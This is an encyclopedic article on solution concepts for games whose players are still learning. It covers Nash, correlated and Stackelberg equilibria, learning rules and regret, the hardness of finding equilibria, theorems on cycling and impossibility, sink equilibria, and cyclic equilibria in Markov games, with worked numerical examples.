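# Non-stationary and active equilibria: solution concepts for games in which opponents learn and can be influenced

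## Games, learning rules and what a Nash equilibrium holds fixed

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one participant's choice depends on the choices of others. A solution concept is a condition that picks out some ways of playing a game as stable. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. This condition suits players who have settled on what to do, but it fits less well when players are still learning, because what one player does today alters what the others will do tomorrow. Pricing programs that adjust to one another's prices are an example. Non-stationary and active equilibria are solution concepts for players who are still learning. In a non-stationary equilibrium, the players' behaviour may keep changing, and an active equilibrium also includes the rules by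 which it changes. Both concepts combine game theory with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from numerical rewards.

### Games and payoffs

A one-shot game has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every joint action (one action per player). Three two-player games are the standard examples. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

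| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

| Bach or Stravinsky | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to attend the same concert but disagree about which one. In matching pennies, the row player wants the coins to match and the column player wants them to differ. This game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

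In a repeated game, players play the same one-shot game, called the stage game, again and again. Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma can unfold in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. A Markov game, or stochastic game, adds states: at each step, the current state and the joint action determine the rewards and the probability of each possible next state. For instance, if two fishing fleets both fish heavily, a full sea might become depleted with probability 0.3. As Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) explain in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, a repeated game is a Markov game with only one stage game, and a Markov decision process, the usual model in single-agent reinforcement learning, is a Markov game with only one agent.

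A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It is stationary if the player uses it unchanged at every step. A repeated game has a single state, so a stationary policy for the prisoner's dilemma is one number, the probability of cooperating. If the row player cooperates with probability 0.5 and the column player with probability 0.25, the row player's expected payoff is −2 per round and the column player's is −1.25.

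Players who meet many times also need a way to combine their rewards over time. The discounted sum multiplies the reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The long-run average reward is the mean reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity. These criteria can rank two prospects in opposite orders. Suppose a player can have −2 in every round, or else −3 in each of the first ten rounds and −1 in every round after that. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted sums are −20 and about −23, so a player who discounts chooses the first prospect. The long-run averages are −2 and −1, so a player who cares only about the average chooses the second, and would do so for any finite number of initial bad rounds.

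### Equilibria of the one-shot game

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against given strategies of the others. If the column player in matching pennies shows heads with probability 0.6, the row player's best response is heads, which earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that are all best responses to one another. John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) defines it by the condition that each player's strategy "maximizes his payoff if the strategies of the others are held fixed". Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize.

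The prisoner's dilemma has one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, which gives each player −2. Matching pennies also has only one, in which both players toss fair coins and average 0. No pair of certain choices is an equilibrium there, because the loser would switch. Bach or Stravinsky has three. In two of them, both players go to the same concert. In the third, each player chooses their own favourite with probability 2/3. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) derives these probabilities for the same table under the game's older name, battle of the sexes. The players miss each other five times in nine and average only 2/3 each, less than either would get if both went to the concert that player likes less.

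Players can do better with a shared signal. Suppose a fair coin sends both to Bach on heads and to Stravinsky on tails. Each then averages 1.5, and neither wants to disobey, because the other will be at the concert the coin chose. This is a correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions in which each player, on learning their own recommended action, still prefers to follow it. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing a recommendation. The two concepts can differ once players have three actions, as Garrido-Merchán shows with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a mediator recommends the same action to both players, choosing rock, paper or scissors with probability 1/3 each. Every round is a draw, and a player who committed to any one action would also average 0, so the coarse condition holds. But a player who hears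 "rock" knows that the opponent heard it too and can win 1 by switching to paper, so this is not a correlated equilibrium.

In all of these equilibria, the players choose at the same time. The Stackelberg value is instead the highest payoff a player can get by first committing publicly to a strategy, to which the other player then best-responds. Shoham and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game.

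| Stackelberg game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The row player earns more from Down than from Up in either column, and the column player's best response to Down is Left, so the only Nash equilibrium is (Down, Left), where the row player earns 2. If the row player publicly commits to Up, the column player chooses Right and the row player earns 3. The row player can do even better by committing to play Down with probability 2/3 and Up otherwise. The column player is then indifferent between Left and Right, and if they choose Right, as is usually assumed, the row player earns 3⅔. In two-player games, a player who can commit to a mixed strategy can always earn at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium.

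### Update rules and regret

An update rule is the rule by which an agent changes its policy after each experience. Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, is one example. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards. After taking $a$ in $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it sets

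$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The bracket is the error in the old estimate, and $\alpha$ decides how much of it to correct at once. The policy follows from the estimates: usually the agent takes the action with the highest one, and with some small probability it picks at random in order to explore. Take a repeated prisoner's dilemma with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and all estimates at zero. If both players cooperate, the learner receives −1 and lowers its estimate for cooperating to −0.1. The estimate for defecting is still 0, so the learner now prefers to defect.

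Multiplicative weights, the second example, comes from learning theory. The learner gives every action $a$ a weight $w_t(a)$, starting at 1, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. Once the opponent has played $b_t$, the learner updates all the weights:

$$w_{t+1}(a) = w_t(a)\, e^{\eta\, u(a,\,b_t)}, \qquad p_{t+1}(a) = \frac{w_{t+1}(a)}{\sum_{a'} w_{t+1}(a')}.$$

Here $u(a,b_t)$ is the payoff that $a$ would have earned in that round and $\eta$ is the step size. In matching pennies with $\eta = 0.1$, if the column player plays heads once, the row player's probability of heads rises from 0.5 to about 0.55. The rule requires more information than Q-learning because the learner must know what the actions it did not take would have earned.

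Learning theorists judge such rules by regret, the shortfall against the best single action in hindsight. Over $T$ rounds in which the learner played $a_1, \dots, a_T$, it is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[u(a,b_t) - u(a_t,b_t)\right].$$

If the row player in matching pennies shows tails in all ten rounds and the column player shows heads in seven of them, the row player scores −4. Showing heads throughout would have scored 4, so the regret is 8, or 0.8 per round. A no-regret learner's average regret falls to zero or below as the number of rounds $T$ grows, whatever the opponent does. Multiplicative weights has this property with a suitable step size. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and $n$ actions, setting $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln n / T}$ keeps the expected regret below $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln n}$, which for two actions and 10,000 rounds is about 59 in total, or 0.006 per round. If all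 players have vanishing average regret, the empirical distribution of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, because regret and coarse correlated equilibrium are both defined by deviations to one fixed action.

The formula compares the learner's actions with alternatives against the same sequence $b_1, \dots, b_T$, as if the opponent would have played it regardless. This can mislead badly when the opponent reacts to the learner. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who cooperates with it for 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma scores −100. Defecting against those same 100 cooperative moves would have scored 0, so the player's regret is 100. But if the player had defected in every round, tit-for-tat would have defected from the second round on, and the player would have scored −198.

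### What a hardness result says

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium without giving a quick way to find it. Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, illustrate this with Sudoku, where checking a completed grid takes seconds but filling one in can be painstaking. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm. The question was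 still open in December 2026, when Lance Fortnow reviewed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

A Nash equilibrium always exists, so NP-hardness, which typically reflects the difficulty of telling whether a solution exists, is the wrong measure of how hard one is to find. The class PPAD covers problems that always have a solution. Its defining problem concerns an enormous graph made up of separate directed lines and loops. Two short programs give the node before and the node after any given node, and the solver is told one node where a line begins and must find another endpoint. Another endpoint exists because that line must stop somewhere, but following the line to it may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also solve this one quickly. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-hard,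 and a fast algorithm for the line problem would in turn find an equilibrium quickly.

Garrido-Merchán lists variants of the problem that linear programming can solve in polynomial time: finding Nash equilibria of two-player zero-sum games, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, and the best commitment in a two-player one-shot game. For general two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1, the best polynomial-time algorithm recorded in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than about 0.31 by changing strategy alone. Under PPAD-ETH, the stronger assumption that the line problem takes nearly exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can bring that figure arbitrarily close to zero.

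A hardness result concerns the worst case over all inputs of growing size. It implies nothing about a particular game, and anyone can solve the three tables above by hand. It also depends on unproven assumptions, which may be false. Two preprints of 2026, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's Claude, report algorithms that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve a basic NP-hard problem. The new algorithms save so little time that, as Deng and colleagues point out, they do not contradict PPAD-ETH. Hardness still matters for learning, because if some set of update rules that require little computation led players quickly to a Nash equilibrium in every game, simulating those players would give the fast algorithm that PPAD-hardness makes implausible.

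### What "fixed" means when the players learn

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating while the others' strategies stay fixed. This definition leaves open what counts as a strategy. In a game with many rounds, the word commonly means either a stationary policy or a history-dependent strategy, which gives the probability of each action after every possible course of play so far. For the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a stationary policy is one number, the probability of cooperating, while a history-dependent strategy is 349,525 numbers, one for each history that can come before a move.

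An update rule and a starting policy together form a history-dependent plan. Q-learning and multiplicative weights, for example, determine the probabilities for the next move from past actions and rewards. This plan can stay fixed while the learner's policy changes from round to round.

In the Stackelberg game, whether the row player can gain by deviating depends on whether the column player's stationary policy or learning rule is held fixed. Suppose first that both players have stationary policies, with the row player always playing Down and the column player always playing Left. This pair passes the Nash test, since switching to Up while the column player keeps playing Left would cut the row player's payoff from 2 to 1. Now suppose that the column player is a learner who starts with Left and then best-responds to the frequencies of the row player's past actions. If the row player always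 plays Down, the learner also plays Left in every round, so the observed play is the same. But the row player can now gain by always playing Up, because the learner then plays Right from the second round on and the row player's long-run average payoff is 3. Shoham and colleagues conclude from this game that learning and teaching cannot be separated when several agents adapt to one another.

There are too many full history-dependent plans to survey, and the folk theorem, a classical result on repeated games, implies that they support a vast range of equilibrium payoffs among sufficiently patient players. Active equilibrium, which *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines over starting policies and update rules, narrows the choice to plans that a learning agent could carry out. Its advantage over Nash equilibrium depends on what counts as a strategy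 in the Nash equilibrium. The Nash test ignores learning if strategies are stationary policies, but full history-dependent plans can already include learning and any attempt to influence another player's learning.

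## How simultaneous learning changes play

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that an action in a given state always has the same distribution of consequences. In a Markov game, this holds for one agent only while the others keep their policies. If the others play $\pi_{-i}$, agent $i$'s action $a_i$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

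where $T$ is the transition rule of the game and $a_{-i}$ is a joint action of the others. The agent's expected reward is a similar average. Take the two fishing fleets again, and assume that the sea becomes depleted with probability 0.3 if both fish heavily and never otherwise. A fleet that fishes heavily runs a 15% risk of depletion if the other does so half the time, and a 24% risk if the other does so 80% of the time. The rules of the game are the same in both cases. As Garrido-Merchán puts it, an independent learner faces a Markov decision process exactly when the other agents are stationary.

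*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts learning algorithms by how they deal with opponents whose behaviour changes. Some ignore the changes, and some forget old data to track them. Others prepare responses to particular kinds of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, or assume that the opponent is modelling them in turn. Forgetting old data would also make sense if the weather had changed. But unlike the weather, other learners respond to the agent. For example, the second fleet may have started fishing more heavily because the first one did.

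A Nash equilibrium in stationary policies is a point where play could settle. It does not specify the path of play, whether that path reaches an equilibrium, or which equilibrium it reaches if there are several. It also leaves out an agent's influence on the others' learning.

Bach or Stravinsky illustrates the last two omissions. The row and column players choose Bach with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and both use gradient ascent, which changes each player's probability by a step size times the slope of that player's own payoff. The slopes are $3q-1$ for the row player and $3p-2$ for the column player. With equal small steps, both players end up at Bach if $p+q$ starts above 1 and at Stravinsky if it starts below 1. From $p=0.7$ and $q=0.2$ they reach Stravinsky, where the row player earns 1 per round. Suppose the row player instead chooses Bach in every round. The column player's slope is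 then 1, so with a step size of 0.05, $q$ climbs from 0.2 to 1 in 16 steps, after which the row player earns 2 per round.

### Matching pennies under gradient ascent

Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so the remaining question is whether play gets there. Write the row player's probability of heads as $\tfrac12+x$ and the column player's as $\tfrac12+y$. The row player's expected payoff is $4xy$ and the column player's is $-4xy$, so the slopes are $4y$ and $-4x$. If both players update at the same moment with step size $\eta$,

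$$x' = x+4\eta y,\qquad y' = y-4\eta x.$$

Squaring and adding makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+16\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

The squared distance from equilibrium therefore grows by the same factor at every step until a player's probability reaches 0 or 1. With $\eta=0.05$, the factor is 1.04. Suppose the row player starts with a 0.6 probability of heads and the column player with 0.5. The next two pairs of probabilities are (0.6, 0.48) and (0.596, 0.46). Play circles the equilibrium about once every 32 steps, and the distance almost doubles each time around. At step 86, the column player's probability would pass 1, so the player has to cap it at 1.

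A smaller step size slows the spiral without reversing it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, play circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) showed that if the players instead take turns to update, their strategies stay bounded and cycle.

Once play reaches the boundary, its course depends on how the players keep their probabilities between 0 and 1. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) analysed a version in which each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and converts the totals into probabilities. In any two-action zero-sum game whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, play that starts away from the equilibrium reaches the boundary after finitely many rounds and stays there, with at least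 one player using a pure action. Yet each player's average strategy converges to the equilibrium, and total regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. In the space of running totals, each turn around the equilibrium adds a constant to the distance from it, and the number of rounds in a turn is proportional to that distance. So $T$ rounds contain on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ turns, each adding a bounded amount of regret.

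### When averages converge and play does not

Many other learning rules behave like gradient ascent. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of no-regret rules in continuous time. The family includes the replicator dynamic, the continuous version of multiplicative weights, in which an action's probability grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the player's current average payoff. In any zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The proof uses two facts. The dynamics preserve volume in the space of accumulated payoffs, so a ball of starting points cannot shrink to a point. Some quantity also stays constant along each path, which keeps play from drifting away. For the replicator dynamic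 in matching pennies, the product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ stays constant, where $p$ and $q$ are now the probabilities of heads. This product is largest at the equilibrium, so play that starts elsewhere can never get there.

These learners have vanishing regret, and in zero-sum games their average strategies approach equilibrium. The equilibrium therefore describes their average play, which can differ from their play in any particular round. If the row player currently shows heads with probability 0.9, a column player who knew this could expect to win 0.8 per round by showing tails, even if the row player's average is one half.

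Outside zero-sum games, what the players earn also can't always be worked out from each player's average play. When a shared coin sends both players in Bach or Stravinsky to the same concert, each averages 1.5. If they tossed separate coins, each would still choose the two concerts equally often but would average only 0.75. The general guarantee for no-regret learners therefore concerns their joint play, and even that need not settle on one coarse correlated equilibrium.

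Sometimes even the averages keep moving. In fictitious play, each player best-responds in every round to the frequencies of the other's past actions. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) traces the study of cycles in learning to Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1964 that fictitious play need not converge to a Nash equilibrium. In the following game, which has the same pattern of preferences as Shapley's, the row player wants to match the column player's letter, and the column player wants to be one letter ahead, with A coming after C.

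| Shapley's pattern | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| C | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each letter with probability 1/3 and averages 1. If fictitious play starts at (A, A) and a player switches only when another letter is strictly better, the players spend 1 round at (A, A), 3 at (A, B), 9 at (B, B), 24 at (B, C), 63 at (C, C) and 162 at (C, A), then return to (A, A) for 414. Each stay is about two and a half times as long as the one before, because new evidence must outweigh a longer record before a player switches. By the time a stay ends, it makes up about 60% of all rounds so far, so the frequencies never settle. The players still do better than at the equilibrium, because in every round of the cycle one of them earns 2 and the other 1.

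The replicator dynamic also approaches a six-step cycle in Shapley's game. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved more generally that a repeating sequence of joint actions is stable under the replicator dynamic exactly when it is stable under the continuous form of fictitious play. They also gave a polynomial-time test of whether a given sequence is stable.

Learning can be far less regular than a cycle. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, proved that the replicator dynamic can imitate essentially any smooth dynamical system. For any such system on a simplex (the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite set), any desired precision and any finite length of time, there is a payoff matrix that makes the replicator dynamic follow the system to that precision for that time, after a smooth change of coordinates. The proof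 approximates the system with polynomials, rewrites these as equations for competing populations, and adds extra dimensions to turn the equations into those of the replicator dynamic. The paper also constructs a game with eleven actions in which play follows the Lorenz system, the standard example of chaos, while regret goes to zero. The theorem rules out any general description of how no-regret learners behave from round to round, though it does not imply that typical games are chaotic.

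### Two impossibility theorems

All of these examples use particular learning rules, which leaves open whether a better rule would always find a Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, ruled out a broad class. A dynamic is uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoff function, but not on the payoff functions of the others:

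$$\dot{x}_i = F_i(x;\,u_i).$$

Gradient ascent and the replicator dynamic are uncoupled, meaning that each player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem about uncoupled dynamics applies to smooth, deterministic dynamics in continuous time that depend only on the current state. It also requires that play return to the equilibrium after any small disturbance, in the strict sense that all eigenvalues of the linearised dynamics there have negative real parts. Hart and Mas-Colell found games with a single equilibrium for which no uncoupled dynamic that meets these conditions converges to equilibrium in all the games with nearly the same payoffs. Without the restriction to uncoupled rules, convergence would be easy to achieve, since players who knew all the payoffs could compute the equilibrium and move straight towards it.

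One of the proofs uses a three-player game due to James Jordan, in which each player has two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. At the only equilibrium, all three choose each action with probability 1/2.

If player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that one way of differing from player 1 pays $a$ instead of 1, player 1's equilibrium probability becomes $a/(1+a)$, the value that leaves player 3 indifferent, and the other two stay at 1/2. A convergent dynamic must stand still at this new equilibrium. Player 1's rule does not depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stand still at the same point in the original game. Varying $a$ extends this to every probability near 1/2, so near the equilibrium, changing player 1's probability alone does not make player 1 move. The same argument applies to the other two players. The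 matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts. This contradicts the stability that the definition of convergence required.

Convergence depends on the assumptions. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled dynamics can converge to correlated equilibria in general, and to Nash equilibria in special families such as two-player zero-sum games. Their later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, allows random experimentation and memory. Recalling the last two rounds is then enough for play to converge almost surely to a pure Nash equilibrium whenever one exists.

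Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, dropped the informational restriction. Their dynamics may depend on the whole game in any way, provided that they are continuous, deterministic and without memory. Their result uses a broad notion of recurrence. A point is chain recurrent if, for every $\epsilon>0$, play can return to it by following the dynamic and making a finite number of jumps smaller than $\epsilon$. Chain recurrent points include resting points, points on cycles and points in more complicated patterns. Charles Conley proved that every path approaches the set of chain recurrent points. Milionis and colleagues counted a dynamic as converging to Nash equilibrium if its chain recurrent points are exactly the Nash equilibria, and they proved that one game with three actions per player has no such dynamic.

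In that game, the Nash equilibria form a closed loop in a four-dimensional strategy space. If they were the only recurrent points, play from every starting point would converge to the loop. The strategy space and the loop would then have the same Conley index, a topological invariant. But their indices differ because only the loop has a hole. Therefore, play from some starting points never converges to the equilibria.

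The game is degenerate, meaning that its continuum of equilibria depends on numerical coincidences in the payoffs. For any non-degenerate game, Milionis and colleagues constructed a dynamic that does converge. It moves straight toward one chosen equilibrium and slows to a halt at any other equilibrium on the way. Allowing approximate equilibria does not entirely remove the obstacle. For some fixed $\epsilon$, there is a positive-measure set of games with payoffs between 0 and 1 for which no dynamic has exactly the $\epsilon$-approximate equilibria as its recurrent points. Numerical estimates in the paper suggest that its method can prove this for $\epsilon$ up to about 0.09.

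Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, concluded that the real barrier is computation. They noted that the direct route also works in degenerate games under weaker definitions of convergence, but that taking even one step of it is as hard as finding the equilibrium, whereas gradient ascent needs little computation per step. Their Impossibility Conjecture is that if some dynamic with polynomial computation per step converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. This does not follow from the PPAD-hardness of finding an equilibrium, because such a dynamic might need exponentially many steps. They proved a weaker version for dynamics with an easily computed measure of progress, assuming that PPAD is strictly larger than the class CLS. The full conjecture remains open.

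### The limit of learning as the solution

One response to learning that does not lead to Nash equilibrium is to treat the long-run outcomes of learning as the solution of the game, as Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed in 2019. Chain recurrent sets are one way to make this precise, but they can be too large to be informative. For example, under the replicator dynamic in matching pennies, the interior paths are closed loops around the equilibrium. Tiny jumps can move play outwards or inwards between neighbouring loops, so every pair of strategies is chain recurrent.

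Sink equilibria are a simpler alternative. They are defined on a graph with one node for each pure joint action, and an arrow from one node to another if a single player can make that switch without lowering their own payoff. A sink equilibrium is a set of nodes that are all reachable from one another and that no arrow leaves. A strict pure Nash equilibrium is a sink with one node, so Bach or Stravinsky has two sinks. In the game with Shapley's pattern, the six joint actions that give 2 to one player and 1 to the other form the only sink. Each has a single outgoing arrow, to the next in the cycle, and the three joint actions with payoffs (0, 0) have only outgoing arrows.

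Sink equilibria exist in every finite game. In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) showed that an algorithm can find them in time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table. No comparably fast algorithm is known for finding Nash equilibria in general, but the result for sink equilibria depends on having the table written out. In graphical games, which describe many players compactly through a network of local interactions, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe such problems are at least as hard as any in NP and probably harder.

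The paper also considers how likely play is to end in each sink. It models noisy learning as a random walk on the graph, in which the chance of each switch is proportional to the gain from it. From the mismatched pair (Bach, Stravinsky), each player would gain 1 by joining the other, so the walk is equally likely to end with both at Bach or both at Stravinsky. Hakim and colleagues can compute these probabilities efficiently for starting distributions over pure joint actions, and they estimate them by simulation for other starting distributions.

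Researchers only partly know how well the graph predicts learning. An attractor is a minimal set that draws in all nearby starting points. Biggar and Shames proved in 2023 that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium, and they conjectured that attractors and sinks match one to one. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved the conjecture with games in which two sinks share an attractor. Play can escape from a sink through mixed strategies, which the graph does not represent. The same paper gives a condition under which the sinks of a two-player game determine the attractors exactly, and it can be checked from small subgames. In their 2026 paper, Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that a sink consisting of a single cycle is an attractor whatever the sizes of the payoff differences. This result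 covers both Shapley's game and Jordan's.

Sink equilibria and chain recurrent sets describe where given learning rules lead, but neither definition depends on whether a player would gain by steering the others' learning. For example, the only sink of the Stackelberg game is its Nash equilibrium, (Down, Left), even though the row player earns more by always choosing Up against a learner.

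## Equilibria whose policies change over time

A cyclic equilibrium keeps the Nash condition that no player gains by deviating, but lets the policies change from step to step. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, defined a cyclic policy as a finite list of stationary policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ that the players use in order, one per step, before starting the list again. What a player can expect from a state then depends on the stage $j$ of the cycle:

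$$Q_i^j(s,a)=R_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i^{j+1}(s'),\qquad V_i^j(s)=\sum_a \pi_j(a\mid s)\,Q_i^j(s,a).$$

Here $a$ is a joint action, $R_i$ is player $i$'s reward, and stage $k+1$ means stage 1. The list is a cyclic equilibrium if, given these values, no player can gain by choosing differently at any stage in any state. In the Nash version, the players randomise independently. In the correlated version, a referee who tracks the stage recommends a joint action drawn from $\pi_j(s)$. A stationary equilibrium is a cycle of length one.

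A cyclic policy runs through its list regardless of what the players have done, unlike tit-for-tat. It also differs from the cycles of gradient ascent in matching pennies, where at every moment some player would do better with another action.

### A game that value iteration cannot settle

Zinkevich and colleagues' example has two states and a discount factor of 3/4. Only player 1 has a choice in state 1, and only player 2 has a choice in state 2.

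| State and choice | Next state | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium, because the players' best responses form a cycle. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 prefers to send, for a discounted total of 9 instead of 4. If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send too, for about 5.1 instead of 4. But if player 2 always sends, player 1 prefers to keep, for 4 instead of nothing. If player 1 always keeps, player 2 also prefers to keep, for 4 instead of nothing.

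In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Randomising is unusual here because the players take turns and see everything. Players normally randomise to avoid being predictable when they move at the same time.

Value iteration, the standard way to solve a Markov decision process, cannot find this equilibrium. The method starts with a guess at the value of each state. It uses the guess to compute $Q$ for every action, picks an equilibrium of the one-shot game that these $Q$ values define in each state, and takes the resulting payoffs as the next guess. But the $Q$ values do not determine the policy. At the stationary equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to the player who chooses, so that player is indifferent. Player 1's probability of sending has to be the one that makes player 2 indifferent, and it cannot be computed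 from the $Q$ values.

Suppose player 2 receives an extra 0.25 whenever player 1 keeps or player 2 sends. The equilibrium $Q$ values stay the same, but player 1 now sends with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every game of this kind has a counterpart with the same equilibrium $Q$ values but a different equilibrium policy. They suggested that storing state values alongside the $Q$ values might avoid this problem, since player 2's value for state 1 differs between these two games (5⅓ in the original, 5 in the modified one).

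Value iteration on the original game, starting from values of zero, is the same as working backwards from a final round. With one round left, both players keep. With two left, player 1 sends, because the reward of 3 that follows is worth 2.25 after discounting, while keeping twice is worth 1.75. With three left, player 2 sends as well. With four left, player 1 goes back to keeping, and with five left, so does player 2. From the second iteration onwards, the choices repeat every five iterations. Each iteration computes the choices for one round earlier than the previous iteration did, so the players must use the policies in reverse order. The table gives the cycle, with the value of each choice followed by the value of the alternative.

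| Stage | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep (5.19; sending 5.13) | Keep (4.37; sending 2.62) |
| 2 | Keep (5.59; sending 3.84) | Keep (4.49; sending 3.49) |
| 3 | Keep (6.12; sending 3.43) | Send (4.66; keeping 4.53) |
| 4 | Send (6.82; keeping 5.57) | Send (4.71; keeping 4.21) |
| 5 | Send (6.10; keeping 4.89) | Keep (4.28; sending 1.96) |

Neither player wants to deviate at any stage. Player 2 sends at stage 3 because player 1 will send back at stage 4, which gives player 2 a reward of 3. Player 1 sends at stage 4 because player 2 will then keep for three rounds. Play settles into this five-round pattern from either state, with average rewards of 1.8 for player 1 and 1.2 for player 2, compared with about 1.21 and 1.13 in the stationary equilibrium. But player 2 does worse in the cycle if play starts at stage 1 in state 1, where its discounted total is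 2.62, compared with 5⅓ in the stationary equilibrium.

For every two-state game of this kind, value iteration that always selects the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff finds an exact cyclic equilibrium after finitely many iterations, whatever the initial guess. In larger games, if two value functions computed $k$ iterations apart differ by at most $\epsilon$, the policies between them form an approximate cyclic equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma^k)$ by deviating. Such a pair must eventually occur because the values are bounded, but the paper does not establish how long this takes or how long the cycle will be.

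Experiments on random games suggest that short cycles are common. Zinkevich and colleagues generated 1,000 deterministic turn-taking games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions, and value iteration converged to a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of them. In games with simultaneous moves, it found a cyclic correlated equilibrium about 99% of the time. In 26% of games with ten states and three actions, none of the eight selection rules they tried led to a stationary equilibrium. The games were all small and had a discount factor of 0.75, so the results provide little evidence about games in which the distant future matters.

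In the two-state game, the players could in principle use the stationary equilibrium instead, and every discounted game with finitely many states and actions has one. Under the long-run average reward, a stationary equilibrium may not exist. *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) describes a three-player game in which all equilibria are cyclic and no stationary policies form even an approximate equilibrium.

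### Backward induction and truncation

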